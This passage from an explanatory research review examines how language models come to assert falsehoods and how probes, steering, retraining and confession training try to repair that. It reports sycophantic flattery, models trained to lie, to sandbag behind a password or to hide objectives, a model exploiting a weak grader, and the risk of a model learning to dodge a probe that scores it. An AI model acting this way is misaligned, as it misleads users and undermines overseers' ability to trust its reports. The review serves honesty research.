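*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduces emergent misalignment but finds it brittle, and argues that some of it may come from surface features of the data and the evaluation. Internal changes, measured on the weights and gradients of the fine-tuning, moved back and forth regardless of whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. Those measures aren't truth probes, so this doesn't refute the shifts above. Still, a single trained model is a poor basis for an exact figure. The persona study gives +0.28 for Llama after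 about 7,000 examples of bad medical advice, but +0.44 in a separate comparison of the same size. The 0.16 gap between them is larger than the +0.124 for character training.

### When fiction starts to look real

Fine-tuning on invented documents can change what a model treats as true about subjects the documents never mention, an effect that *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* calls reality drift. In its experiments, the documents gave models a hidden habit, such as promoting themselves, and the models were then asked whether unrelated people, places and companies were real. Qwen3-14B's estimate of the probability that Harry Potter is real rose from 1% to 55%.

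Truth probes confirmed that the models distinguished less between real and made-up things. On statements that something exists, the gap in probe scores between the two fell from 30.0 to 9.7 points in Qwen3-14B and from 28.6 to 11.1 in Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen's answers gave made-up things more credibility, whereas on the probe it was mainly real things that scored lower.

The damage depended on which model the researchers trained. When they trained the base model on the documents and added the resulting weight changes to the post-trained model, the gap fell only to 18.6 and 20.7 points, although the model's answers showed the intended beliefs just as strongly. In the OLMo 3 family, changes learned at any stage after supervised fine-tuning blurred the distinction much more than changes learned before it. The researchers suspect that the documents interfere with what the model learned in post-training.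 If so, adding preference training to a finished assistant might also do more damage than the same training done earlier, but they tested only training on documents.

Fine-tuning can also make a truth direction track truth more accurately. Laubrock fitted probes on simple statements such as "Paris is in France" and applied them to negated ones. In two base models, the probes tended to score false negated statements above true ones (d′ = −1.28 and −1.43), apparently because the direction tracked whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the "not". After supervised fine-tuning, probes fitted the same way tended to score the true statements higher (d′ = +0.69 and +3.05). A different probe could recover the truth of the negated statements even in the base models, so fine-tuning had aligned the general truth direction with information the models already had.

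### What separates shallow from deep changes

More training generally moves the estimates further. Shifts on the historical claims rose from +0.21 after 4,000 examples of bad medical advice to +0.28 after about 7,000 and +0.51 after training on three harmful datasets, though in the most heavily trained models some of the rise also appeared in the control statements. The amount of training can't be the whole explanation, because when Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 7,049 answers in the voice of Ada Lovelace, the shift was +0.17, versus +0.44 for bad medical advice in the same comparison. The Lovelace model defended its character's beliefs only 3.3% of the time.

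Variety in the training data helps a false belief spread to other answers. When Sutradhar and Roger trained a model to absorb facts from its prompt, documents about only 100 facts produced most of the gain, raising its use of new facts to 65% of answers. Increasing the number to 10,000 facts added another 21 points. Their model also kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones, while models trained on documents about a single fact lost it. But the harmful medical data covered only one subject and still changed claims about history. Narrow data can have wide effects if a model learns something general from it, such as what sort of speaker it is.

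Training is less likely to change what a model treats as true when the new claim conflicts with what the model already knows. Slocum and colleagues found that plausible falsehoods were the easiest to implant. Conflict with existing knowledge also seems to make associations between ideas harder to change. Jose and Stastny used about 59 million tokens of documents to create a new link between cheating and a style of ethical reasoning, but about 200 million tokens failed to undo the existing link between cheating and bad conduct.

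It may also matter whether the context explains why the model is saying false things. The persona fine-tuning used a system prompt that named the character, so the model could learn to say the aether exists when speaking as Darwin without changing its other answers. The bad medical advice, by contrast, was in the assistant's ordinary voice. In the reality-drift experiments, putting a marker before every training document removed most of the drift but also weakened the habit. This explanation fits all of these results, but it is a guess, because none of the experiments varied the context's explanation while holding everything else fixed.

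Given these conditions, approval training is most likely to change what a model treats as true when nearly all raters share a misconception, such as the belief that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. That claim is plausible, and raters would repeatedly reward the model for stating it in the assistant's own voice, with no sign that it was playing a part.

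## Can steering toward internal knowledge repair dishonesty?

Engineers can change what a model says without retraining it by altering its activations while it runs. Whether this makes the model more truthful depends on what training changed. For example, an engineer could try two repairs for the four changes that made a model tell a user that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. One doubles a, the weight of the internal estimate in the answer. The other removes the cue of the user's wish before it affects the rest of the computation.

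| What training changed | Before repair | Weight on the estimate doubled | Cue removed early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | +1, "true" | −4 + 3 = −1, "false" | −2, "false" |
| Indifference | +0.1, "true" | −0.8 + 0.5 = −0.3, "false" | −0.4, "false" |
| Moved estimate | +1.5, "true" | 2 + 0.5 = +2.5, "true" | +1, "true" |
| Cue-dependent estimate | +1.5, "true" | 2 + 0.5 = +2.5, "true" | −2, "false" |

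Doubling the weight on the model's internal estimate repairs flattery and indifference because the estimate still favours "false". If training moved the estimate itself, the same change raises the chance of the wrong answer, "true", from 82% to 92%. It also backfires when the estimate depends on a cue. In that case the engineer has to intervene before the cue shifts the estimate, which in a real model means choosing an early enough layer.

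A successful repair is also evidence that the model knew the right answers but wasn't giving them. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, that their repairs contain no information about the questions used to test them. If such a repair produces more right answers, the model must already have had the knowledge. A failed repair is much weaker evidence that the model lacked the knowledge, because the repair method may just have been poor.

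### How steering works

Steering usually takes four steps:

1. Find a direction. The researcher collects activations from contrasting cases, such as honest and dishonest replies to the same question, and subtracts one average from the other to get a vector v.
2. Choose a layer and a strength α by trying several on a small set of questions.
3. Add the vector. At the chosen layer, h becomes h + αv for each token the model writes, and the remaining layers run as usual.
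4. Measure the target behaviour, and also measure abilities that should not change, such as exam scores and fluency.

The same vector is added for every question, so it contains no information about the Great Wall. In the small model, adding it seems closer to adding a constant to the sum than to doubling a. A constant of −2 changes the flattering model's sum from +1 to −1, which gives the right answer. But it also changes the sum for a neutral question about a true statement with t = 1.5 to −0.5, which gives the wrong answer. Steering increases the weight on the estimate only if the later layers respond to the vector roughly as they would to a request for honesty, by relying more on what the model knows. A fair test therefore has to include true statements and users who are right.

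*Representation Engineering* (2023), an early work on such directions, derived one by contrasting a model told to be honest about a set of true statements with the same model told to be dishonest about them. The direction identified which instruction the model had received in over 90% of new cases, and the researchers then used it to make the model more or less honest. Because the contrast was between instructions, the direction may represent the instruction more than the truth of any statement.

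### Inference-time intervention

The best-known method for making models more truthful comes from *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023). The paper starts from a gap in LLaMA-7B, a base model. On TruthfulQA, probes judged whether a given answer was true with an accuracy 40 percentage points higher than that of the model's own written answers. The comparison favors the probes, which can get 50% by guessing and don't have to write an answer. Preference training can't explain the gap, because LLaMA-7B never had any.

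They fitted one probe to the output of each attention head, at the last token of a question followed by an answer. Many heads did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3%. They chose the 48 best heads and changed each one's output x to

x + α σ θ,

where θ points from the average false answer to the average true one, σ is the standard deviation of activations along θ, and α was 15. They repeated this for every token the model wrote. Because the added vector is constant, an engineer can also build it permanently into the model at almost no running cost.

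The next table compares the method on LLaMA-7B with two alternatives, each using 5% of the TruthfulQA questions. The combined score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by always replying "I have no comment".

| Method | Truthful | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 31.6% | 30.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47.1% | 36.1% |
| Examples in the prompt | 49.5% | 49.5% |
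| Inference-time intervention | 49.1% | 43.5% |
| Examples and intervention | 53.5% | 51.4% |

Putting examples in the prompt worked better than steering alone, and adding steering to the examples helped little. Steering helped more on models that had supervised instruction tuning. Alpaca's combined score doubled, from 32.5% to 65.1%. Vicuna's truthful answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but its combined score rose only from 51.5% to 74.0%, which implies that the share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%. Stronger steering produced more refusals to comment and made LLaMA-7B slightly worse at predicting ordinary web text.

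These results don't establish that the model was drawing on its internal estimates. Many of the wrong answers in TruthfulQA are popular misconceptions, so a vector that made the model generally sceptical would also raise its score. Li and colleagues found that the same vector, with no further tuning, also raised accuracy from 46.6% to 51.3% on questions people had typed into Google, from 35.7% to 40.2% on the MMLU exam, and from 89.6% to 91.1% on trivia. General scepticism is unlikely to explain these gains, but they are much smaller than the gain on TruthfulQA.

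Later work found steering unreliable in general. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied widely between samples and was often the opposite of what was intended. The vectors worked better when the differences between paired training examples pointed in similar directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that vectors often transfer poorly to prompts unlike their source prompts. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. Many models didn't improve and some got worse, although the original studies had reported good results on a handful of models.

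### Why a probe that reads well may steer badly

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions from TruthfulQA, then objected to the answers ("I don't think that's right, are you sure?") and counted how often the models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one. In Gemma, a probe on the residual stream (the activations that pass from layer to layer) distinguished cases where the model switched from cases where it kept its answer with 99.6% accuracy, but steering along the probe's direction had no effect.

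| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B, correct answers abandoned | Llama-3.2-3B, correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Residual stream, probe direction | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Attention heads, probe direction | 34.4% | 25.0% |

Steering the attention heads was the only intervention that helped in both models. The percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA. If that is right, Gemma abandoned 35 of 86 correct answers without steering and 31 of 90 with it, a small difference. Llama's count fell from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84, a much clearer effect, though steering in random directions also lowered its rate by nine points. On two other question sets, head steering beat the system prompt in three of four comparisons, mostly by small margins.

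A probe can detect sycophancy very accurately, yet steering along its direction may barely change what the model uses to choose its answer. Suppose, as an invented example, that an activation has two numbers, x and y, and the later layers use only x to choose the answer. Both numbers are 2 higher on average in sycophantic cases, but within each group x has a variance of 4 and y has a variance of 0.25. If the two vary independently, the best linear probe weights each number by its difference in averages divided by its variance, which gives 2/4 = 0.5 for x and 2/0.25 = 8 for y. The probe therefore relies almost entirely on y. A push of length 4 along the probe's direction moves x by only 0.25, while an equal push along the difference between the averages moves it by 2.8.

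This may be why Li and colleagues got a combined score of 42.3% by steering along the difference between averages, but only 34.8% with the probe's own weights. Random directions gave 31.2%, close to the unsteered model's 30.5%. In the sycophancy experiment, y could be as simple as an apology. Gemma's sycophantic replies often open with phrases such as "You are correct to question me!", so a probe that detects such a phrase may only be detecting that Gemma has already given in.

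Genadi and colleagues favour a different explanation, that steering makes the model attend less to the user's objection. The heads they steered attended mostly to that objection and to the model's own apology. But the intervention changes a head's output after its attention weights are computed, so it more likely weakens the objection's effect than the head's attention to it.

They also steered Gemma along the truthful direction from inference-time intervention. Both its first and second answers became more accurate, but it abandoned correct answers about as often as before. The two directions were slightly opposed, with an average cosine similarity of −0.22. In the small model's terms, truthful steering makes the answer follow the facts more closely, while the other intervention lowers c, the weight of the user's wish. Steering a model toward the truth therefore may not stop it from abandoning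 correct answers.

### One vector or two?

Steering may also need separate vectors for disputes over facts and disputes over opinions. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, wrote conversations in which a user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, the assistant corrects the claim or takes a neutral position, and the user pushes back. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B then wrote the assistant's next reply. The researchers computed a vector for each kind of sycophancy from the average difference between replies in which the model gave in and replies in which it did not.

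In Gemma, the factual and opinion vectors were closely aligned, with a cosine similarity of +0.84, and either vector could change either kind of sycophancy by 64 to 82 percentage points. In Llama, the similarity was −0.11. The opinion vector changed opinion sycophancy by 59 points, while the factual vector changed it by only 19. The factual vector changed factual sycophancy by 22 points, and the opinion vector changed it by 11.

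A single combined vector should work less well in Llama than in Gemma because the two vectors it combines are less aligned in Llama. If two vectors of equal length have a cosine similarity of s, a push along their average direction has a component along each of them equal to √((1 + s)/2) of the push's length. That is 96% in Gemma and 67% in Llama. A stronger push makes up for the loss, but it also disturbs everything else more.

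Baez and colleagues compared the two approaches only in Llama. They used the strongest steering at which fewer than 10% of replies were neither clearly sycophantic nor clearly firm, since a rise in such replies suggests that steering is damaging the text.

| Steering in Llama-3.1-8B | Lowest factual sycophancy | Lowest opinion sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| One combined vector | 11% | 14% |
| Separate factual and opinion vectors | 9% | 7% |

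The two-point gain on facts could come from tuning, because two adjustable strengths give more settings to choose the best result from. The seven-point gain on opinions is more convincing. The best layer for steering Llama was layer 10 of 32, at the early edge of the range searched, so an even earlier layer might have worked better. In the same model, a preference for the right answer forms only around layers 16 to 19, as described earlier. Steering at layer 10 would therefore act before a user's opinion had shifted that preference, if the opinion shifts it at all.

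However, a low sycophancy rate doesn't guarantee a truthful reply. One reply that the study counts as non-sycophantic reads "Okay, I understand you disagree. It's good to question and explore beliefs!" The model doesn't accept the false claim about Christian doctrine, but it doesn't repeat its correction either. The labels also depend heavily on wording. A classifier that saw only the text separated factual cases almost as well as probes on the activations did, with an AUROC of 0.97 against 0.98 in Gemma and 0.88 against 0.91 in Llama, so the vectors may partly encode phrases of apology. For opinions, this repair can at most keep the model to its earlier position.

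Vennemeyer and colleagues, who found separate directions for agreeing with users who are right and users who are wrong, warn that steering against agreement in general can also suppress truthful agreement. Even with separate directions, steering one behavior can change another. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering praise changed praise by 39 points on average across layers, but it also changed one of the two kinds of agreement by about 8.

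### Steering only where it is needed

Some of the damage from steering comes from adding the vector to tokens that don't need it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* therefore checks each token before steering it. The researchers took 50 scenarios in which the model had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in code, and the affected user asked about it. They generated honest and deceptive replies by changing only the last instruction in the system prompt, then fitted a direction and a threshold that separated the two kinds of reply. During generation, they steered only tokens below the threshold.

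The next table shows three ways of steering, with an invented threshold of 0. The uniform push adds 4 to every token. The target method moves each token below the threshold to a fixed value, also 4 here. The mirror method moves each of those tokens to the same distance above the threshold as it was below it.

| Position along the honesty direction | Uniform push | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
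| −3 | +1 | +4 | +3 |
| −0.5 | +3.5 | +4 | +0.5 |
| +2 | +6 | +2 | +2 |

All three methods restored most of the honesty that a deceptive system prompt had removed from Llama-3.3-70B, working best around layer 26 of 80, but their side effects differed. The uniform push lowered scores on three tests of general ability even at its best settings, and it made the model repeat itself in long conversations. The mirror method preserved ability best. The target method reduced ability somewhat in Llama because neutral text often fell below the honesty threshold, so the method pushed it as hard as lies.

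With the same vector, the model's honesty score on *The MASK Benchmark* rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with the target method and 75.5% with the mirror method. That score probably counts evasions as honest, so some of the gain may come from evasive answers. The researchers also had language models play Among Us, a game in which hidden impostors try to deceive the other players. Steering only the impostors toward honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with the target method and 80% with the mirror method. This is good evidence that the vector affects deception that no prompt has asked for.

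They then tested a version of Llama that they had fine-tuned on risky financial advice, which lowered its MASK honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering with the original model's vector raised it to 79.4% with the target method. This doesn't establish their conclusion that the fine-tuning left the honesty direction unrotated, because an old vector still works after a moderate rotation. For example, Sturgeon and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.58 between old and new truth directions, which means that 58% of the old vector's length still lies along the new direction. The steered model was also far more honest than the original, so the vector did more than undo the fine-tuning, and its effect can't show which part of the model the fine-tuning had changed.

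### Comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues compared the main repairs in five settings with Claude models, three of them specially trained to lie or hide something. One model gave poor answers to mathematics problems unless the prompt contained a password, and another followed a coded instruction but denied doing so. The researchers used no labelled examples from these settings, because in the cases that matter most nobody can check whether the model is honest. The methods built on TruthfulQA did not have this restriction.

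The average honesty rate across the five settings started at 27%. Fine-tuning on unrelated examples of honest behaviour raised it to 52%, and adding prompts that encourage honesty raised it to 65%. Steering helped, but less than simple prompting or fine-tuning. Adding random noise to the activations, in the hope of disrupting whatever kept the information hidden, helped only with the password model.

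The steering in this comparison was fairly basic. Its vector came from a single pair of replies, one confessing a harmful goal and one denying it, and the researchers tried only a few strengths at a middle layer. The group that developed the threshold methods blames weak results like these on poor training data for the vector and not searching enough for the right layer. They estimate that their steering removed 60% of dishonest answers on MASK, against 15% for the Anthropic version. But the two groups used different models, and the newer work compared its steering with unsteered models, not with a fine-tuned one. It is still unclear which method is best when all are well tuned.

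*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) compares methods for reducing dishonesty that developers had trained into released models. Two Qwen3 models often made false claims about topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but sometimes answered correctly, so they had at least some of the knowledge. The researchers tried steering at two depths, with vectors from either a single pair of replies or a larger truthfulness dataset. Three other methods were the most reliable: putting examples of truthful answers in the prompt, fine-tuning on general honesty, and having the model continue plain text without the chat format. None of them removed all the falsehoods.

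The success of plain text suggests that the false answers depend partly on the model's role as an assistant, a cue that the engineer can remove. But the most effective text also introduced a character called "Unbiased AI", so it replaced the assistant role with another.

### Choosing among answers, or not answering

An engineer can also use the model's internal estimates without changing any activations. The model writes several answers to the same question, a probe scores each one, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer. If they all score below a cutoff, it returns "I don't know" instead. This takes extra computation but doesn't make the text less fluent.

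Suppose a model gives a true answer 30% of the time and a probe picks between two sampled answers. Both are true in 9% of cases, and exactly one is true in 42%. When exactly one is true, the probe picks it with probability equal to its AUROC, provided it ranks answers to the same question as well as it ranks answers to different ones. At an AUROC of 0.85, the final answer is true in 0.09 + 0.42 × 0.85, or about 45% of cases. With eight samples, at least one is true 94% of the time, but the probe must then rank a true answer above more false ones. Selection can't help when the model never produces the true answer, and Bottman and Oblomkov's collapsed puzzle models almost never gave the honest verdict.

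To choose between answers, a system needs the probe only to rank them correctly, but to abstain it also needs a cutoff that still works after training. The frozen probe on the collapsed puzzle models could therefore still have helped to choose between answers, but a system that used the probe's old cutoff to decide when to abstain would have accepted many false verdicts.

Selection also has an advantage over steering when a user's opinion has shifted the model's estimate of what is true. The probe can score each candidate answer in a separate pass, as a bare statement without the user's message, whereas steering acts within the conversation, where that message is still present. If training has shifted the estimate in every context, selection fails too, because the probe will consistently score the false answer highest.

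Instead of using a probe, researchers can ask the model to judge its own statements. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues asked the dishonest models whether their own statements were truthful and got an average AUROC of 0.82. Using the honesty-trained version as the judge raised it to 0.88, and truth probes did worse than both of these simpler methods. Casademunt and colleagues also found that the censored models judged their own answers nearly as well as an uncensored model did, but in their tests, probes trained on unrelated data were about as accurate and took less compute. Probes may have done better in those tests because the censored models made false claims about history, which resemble the statements that truth probes usually learn from, while some of the Claude models lied about their own goals and instructions.

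Detectors trained on one kind of lie may also fail on another. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies that open models had produced. On unfamiliar kinds of lie, the detectors barely beat models that were only prompted, and larger prompted models often did better than the detectors. An abstention rule based on such a detector could therefore work in testing but let through new kinds of falsehood once deployed.

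Some of these failures may come from the test cases. Cooney, Africa and Irving show in *Did you lie?* that models trained to lie for research often don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. They built 13 reasoning models and used each one's written reasoning to check its hidden belief. Without such a check, a model may believe its false statement, in which case a detector that classifies the statement as sincere is right, and neither steering nor selection has a truer answer to bring out.

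## Can retraining repair dishonesty, and what does it change inside?

Steering leaves the weights alone, so the model goes back to giving false answers when the steering stops. Retraining changes the weights, but a model can learn to stop giving a false answer without becoming more honest. For example, the flattering model tells a user who wants to hear it that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon (a = 1, c = 3, d = 0, t = −2). Four changes would each make it answer "false" in that conversation. The table shows how each change affects its answers in three other cases: another false claim with t = −2 in the same kind of prompt, the same claim in a new kind of conversation, and a neutral question about a true statement with t = 2.

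| What retraining changed | The trained claim | Another false claim, same kind of prompt | Another false claim, new kind of conversation | True statement, neutral question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's wish counts less everywhere (c = 0.5) | −1.5, "false" | −1.5, "false" | −1.5, "false" | +2, "true" |
| Fact taught more firmly (t = −5 for the Wall) | −2, "false" | +1, "true" | +1, "true" | +2, "true" |
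| User's wish counts less only in prompts like the training ones | −1.5, "false" | −1.5, "false" | +1, "true" | +2, "true" |
| Model says "false" more often to everyone (d = −2.5) | −1.5, "false" | −1.5, "false" | −1.5, "false" | −0.5, "false" |

Only the first change repairs the reporting rule. The answer to the trained claim is "false" in all four rows, so we can't distinguish the changes by testing that claim alone.

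### Training on disagreement

The most direct method is to train the model on examples of an assistant correcting mistaken users. In DPO, the correction is the preferred answer and the agreement is the rejected one. Pandey's DPO training made Mistral-7B-Instruct much less sycophantic and barely changed what a probe could read from its activations. The training also included examples where the user was right, which guards against the problem in the last row of the table.

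Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Euston*, addressed a mathematical kind of sycophancy, in which a model asked to prove a false theorem produces a confident proof. They took statements from research papers and made a corrupted counterpart of each, giving 3,026 pairs. They then used GRPO to train a reasoning model with 8 billion weights on verdicts instead of conversations, with a reward of 1 for the right verdict ("true" or "false") and 0 for anything else. Always answering "false" would earn the reward only half the time.

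The paper's percentages are enough to work out how the model judged 200 true and 200 false statements that were not used in training.

| | True statements: called true | called false | no verdict | False statements: called true | called false | no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42 | 77 | 81 | 53 | 76 | 71 |
| After training | 97 | 103 | 0 | 41 | 158 | 1 |

Most of the model's improvement after training appears to have come from better judgment and from finishing its answers, with only a small shift toward answering "false". Cheng and colleagues conclude that the model became more sceptical, since the number of true statements it called false rose from 77 to 103. But before training, the model often ran out of space before reaching a verdict. Among the statements it did judge, it called 65% of the true ones false before training and 51.5% afterwards, while the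 share of false ones it called false rose from 59% to 79%. "False" made up 62% of all its verdicts before training and 65% afterwards. However, the statements it managed to judge before training may have been unrepresentative.

The model still rejects half of all true statements. Cheng and colleagues calculate that if 1% of the statements in a body of work were wrong, only about 1.5% of the model's warnings would be correct.

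The training statements came from papers published up to 2025 and the evaluation statements from 2026, so the model can't have simply memorized the answers. But its new skill didn't clearly carry over to sycophancy, the behaviour that motivated the work. Its score on a separate benchmark's sycophancy test rose only from 14.6% to 19.5%, which is within the noise for 61 problems. This result fits the pattern in the third row of the table, but the test is too small to confirm it.

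After training, accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 69.2% to 65.0%, which could be chance. On the attempts that the model finished, it fell from 89.5% to 71.3%. Some of this second drop occurred because the original model more often failed to finish hard problems, so the attempts it did finish were on easier problems on average. An earlier run with fewer training pairs ended much lower, at 40.0%. Supervised fine-tuning on the same pairs improved the model's ability to distinguish true from false statements by only about five points, compared with 28 for GRPO, although Cheng and colleagues reconstructed the supervised figures from old logs.

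These results all measure the model's answers. Before training, its verdicts had almost no relation to the truth, so it may have learned either to check mathematics more carefully or to report a distinction that its activations already contained. Fitting a probe to the original model's activations on the same pairs would help decide between these explanations. If the probe separated true from corrupted statements well, at least part of what training changed must have been how the model reports that distinction.

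*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tests for blanket disagreement in conversations by challenging a model's right answers as well as its wrong ones. Each challenge offers invented evidence, for a wrong answer if the model was right and for the right answer if it was wrong. The test counts "regressive" changes, from right to wrong, separately from "progressive" changes, from wrong to right. A stubborn model rarely changes its answer, while an honest one should move toward the truth more often than away from it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a simpler control, in which the user correctly claims that 18 − 12 = 6 and the assistant agrees. A detector that flags this reply has learned to spot repetition, and a retrained model that won't agree has learned to contradict people.

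### Feedback after the outcome is known

In the imaginary shop, approval training rewarded false claims because customers rated the chatbot before they saw what they had bought. Liang and colleagues propose a repair called hindsight simulation, which delays the rating. The simulated customer talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, and a language model then simulates what follows, such as whether the television has the resolution the customer needed. The customer compares the two services only after learning this. The training algorithm (PPO or DPO) stays the same.

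In the earlier example, a trusting customer gave a false claim an average rating of 0.6, while an honest "no" got 0. With hindsight, the customer learns that the feature is missing and rates the false claim −1, the value of an unsuitable product. The honest answer still gets 0. The customer's trust no longer affects the rating. The reward now also depends on whether the product has the feature, which creates an incentive for the chatbot's claims to match the table.

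Liang and colleagues express this as a difference between two averages. Immediate feedback averages the possible outcomes over the customer's beliefs, which the chatbot's words can change, while hindsight averages them over the simulator's probabilities, which don't depend on the chatbot's claims. The simulator doesn't have to be perfectly accurate. Suppose it wrongly delivers a working feature, worth +1, in 30% of the cases where the feature is missing. A false claim then earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, still less than honesty. If the error rate exceeded 50%, false claims would again earn more than honesty, but the chatbot couldn't raise that rate by anything it said.

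Hindsight also penalizes paltering, because a purchase based on misleading but true statements turns out just as badly as one based on a lie. When Llama-2-7B trained with hindsight, the customers' real benefit rose above zero instead of falling below it. In one conversation, a customer wanted an 8K television, but none of the three options was 8K. The approval-trained model claimed that two were, while the hindsight-trained model said none was. Llama-3-8B also served simulated customers better after hindsight training when recommending restaurants and advising on university courses.

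Liang and colleagues then tested the shop models on TruthfulQA and two other benchmarks without further training. The hindsight-trained models did better than the approval-trained ones, which scored lower than they had before training. The shopping conversations don't cover the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, so the models can't have learned the right answers from them. Either the change in the reporting rule carried over or the models became more cautious in general, and testing them on true but surprising statements would help to tell which. Probes could show whether training also changed the models' estimates, but nobody seems to have applied them to the shop models.

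Delayed feedback removes the reward for a pleasing falsehood only when the falsehood has consequences that the simulation can show. A shop customer discovers a missing feature, but someone told that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon will probably never find out that it isn't. If the simulator shares the misconception, the simulated hindsight will confirm it.

### Training a model to confess

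OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report on its own answers. After the model answers, a system message asks it for a confession, which lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores only the confession's honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, OpenAI used this procedure in about a quarter of the training.

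Suppose a model cheats on a coding task and a careless grader gives its answer a reward of 1. If the model admits the cheating in the answer, the answer gets 0. If it admits the cheating only in its separate confession, the answer keeps its 1 and the confession gets another 1 for honesty. If it denies the cheating there, the confession gets 0. The policy with the highest reward is then to cheat and confess.

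OpenAI trained both a model's answers and its confessions, in which it reports its own failures, on scores from a weak grader that the model could fool. The answers got worse as the model learned to exploit the grader, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth, with evidence, is usually easier than inventing a consistent false account. This may not be true for a more capable model or for failures that leave no evidence.

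Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in only 4.4% of cases. As worded, this is a share of all cases, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed must be higher. If the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, it failed to confess 22% of its misbehaviour. The figure also doesn't show how much of the honesty came from the training, because the original model might have confessed to most of its misbehaviour when asked.

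OpenAI found that nearly all missed confessions came from confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't detected. We would expect this if confession training creates a second reporting rule based on the same internal estimates. A model that flatters a user by agreeing with their claim about the Great Wall could confess, because it still internally rates the claim as false. If its estimate had changed to "true", it would sincerely report that its answer was accurate. Confessions therefore can't correct a false belief, and they don't correct the answer given to the user. OpenAI presents them as a way to expose misbehaviour.

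Li (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, used supervised fine-tuning instead. (This is a different Li from the one who introduced inference-time intervention.) The training examples show a model making an occasional factual mistake and admitting it when asked. Li then gave the trained models a hidden harmful objective alongside the user's task and questioned them about it. Their answers identified the hidden objectives almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.98, while the original model lied every time and scored 0. The factual questions in training contained nothing about these objectives, so the fine-tuning must have changed how the models reported information they already had. But the objectives were in the models' prompts, and it is easier to show that a model will disclose what is in its prompt than that it will disclose stored knowledge.

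Wang, Treutlein and colleagues tried several ways of training Claude models to reserve a marked section of their output for honest statements. None did better than training the assistant to be honest in general and then asking it to use the marked section, so the separate channel may not be the important part.

### Rewards from internal readings

If a model's activations show that a statement is false while the model asserts it, training could use the activations to set the reward. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Language Reward Models* (Macijauskas, 2023), a Cambridge dissertation, is an early attempt. It combines truth probes with existing language models to build reward models, then uses them for reinforcement learning. The method failed with GPT-2 XL but improved Vicuna's answers on the target dataset without lowering its scores on general tests. In the dissertation, "truthfulness" means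 only answering yes-or-no questions correctly.

Such a reward can correct only the claims that the probe scores correctly. If the probe scores "visible from the Moon" as false, rewarding low-scoring answers less will bring the model's assertions into line with its estimate. If that estimate has shifted toward the myth, or the probe tracks common opinion, the same reward teaches the model to repeat the myth more firmly. When the probe reads a different model from the one being trained, the reward also reflects that other model's knowledge, so a better score no longer shows what the trained model knew.

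In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT using probes on a frozen copy of the model. They started from about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labelled the claims in the answers as supported or invented, and the researchers trained probes to predict those labels from the frozen model's activations. When a probe flagged a claim, the model in training had to maintain, retract or correct it in a separate context. Other probes scored the retraction or correction, and this score was the main part of the reward. Scoring with probes cost about 90 times less than scoring with Gemini.

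The full system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model, but most of the reduction came from the monitoring. Inserting corrections into the answer while the model was writing it accounted for 35 of the 58 points, the corrections themselves for 13, and the retrained model's own answers for only 10. A version that kept the corrections outside the answer reduced false claims by 31%, about the same as the original model with monitoring and inserted corrections. The system therefore largely repairs answers at run time, and retraining improves the result. The probe's labels came from outside the model, but it can predict them only from information in the frozen model's activations. This suggests that the original model's activations already contained signs of doubt about many of its false claims.

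*Drop the Act* (2026) also uses a fixed probe on a frozen copy, to discourage reasoning steps that are only for show. The probe is accurate, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99 on new examples from four domains. However, one of the paper's main measures of success is how often this same probe flags the trained model's reasoning. An improvement on that measure could mean that the reasoning became more faithful, or only that the model learned to write text that the probe doesn't flag. Distinguishing the two would require an independent measure.

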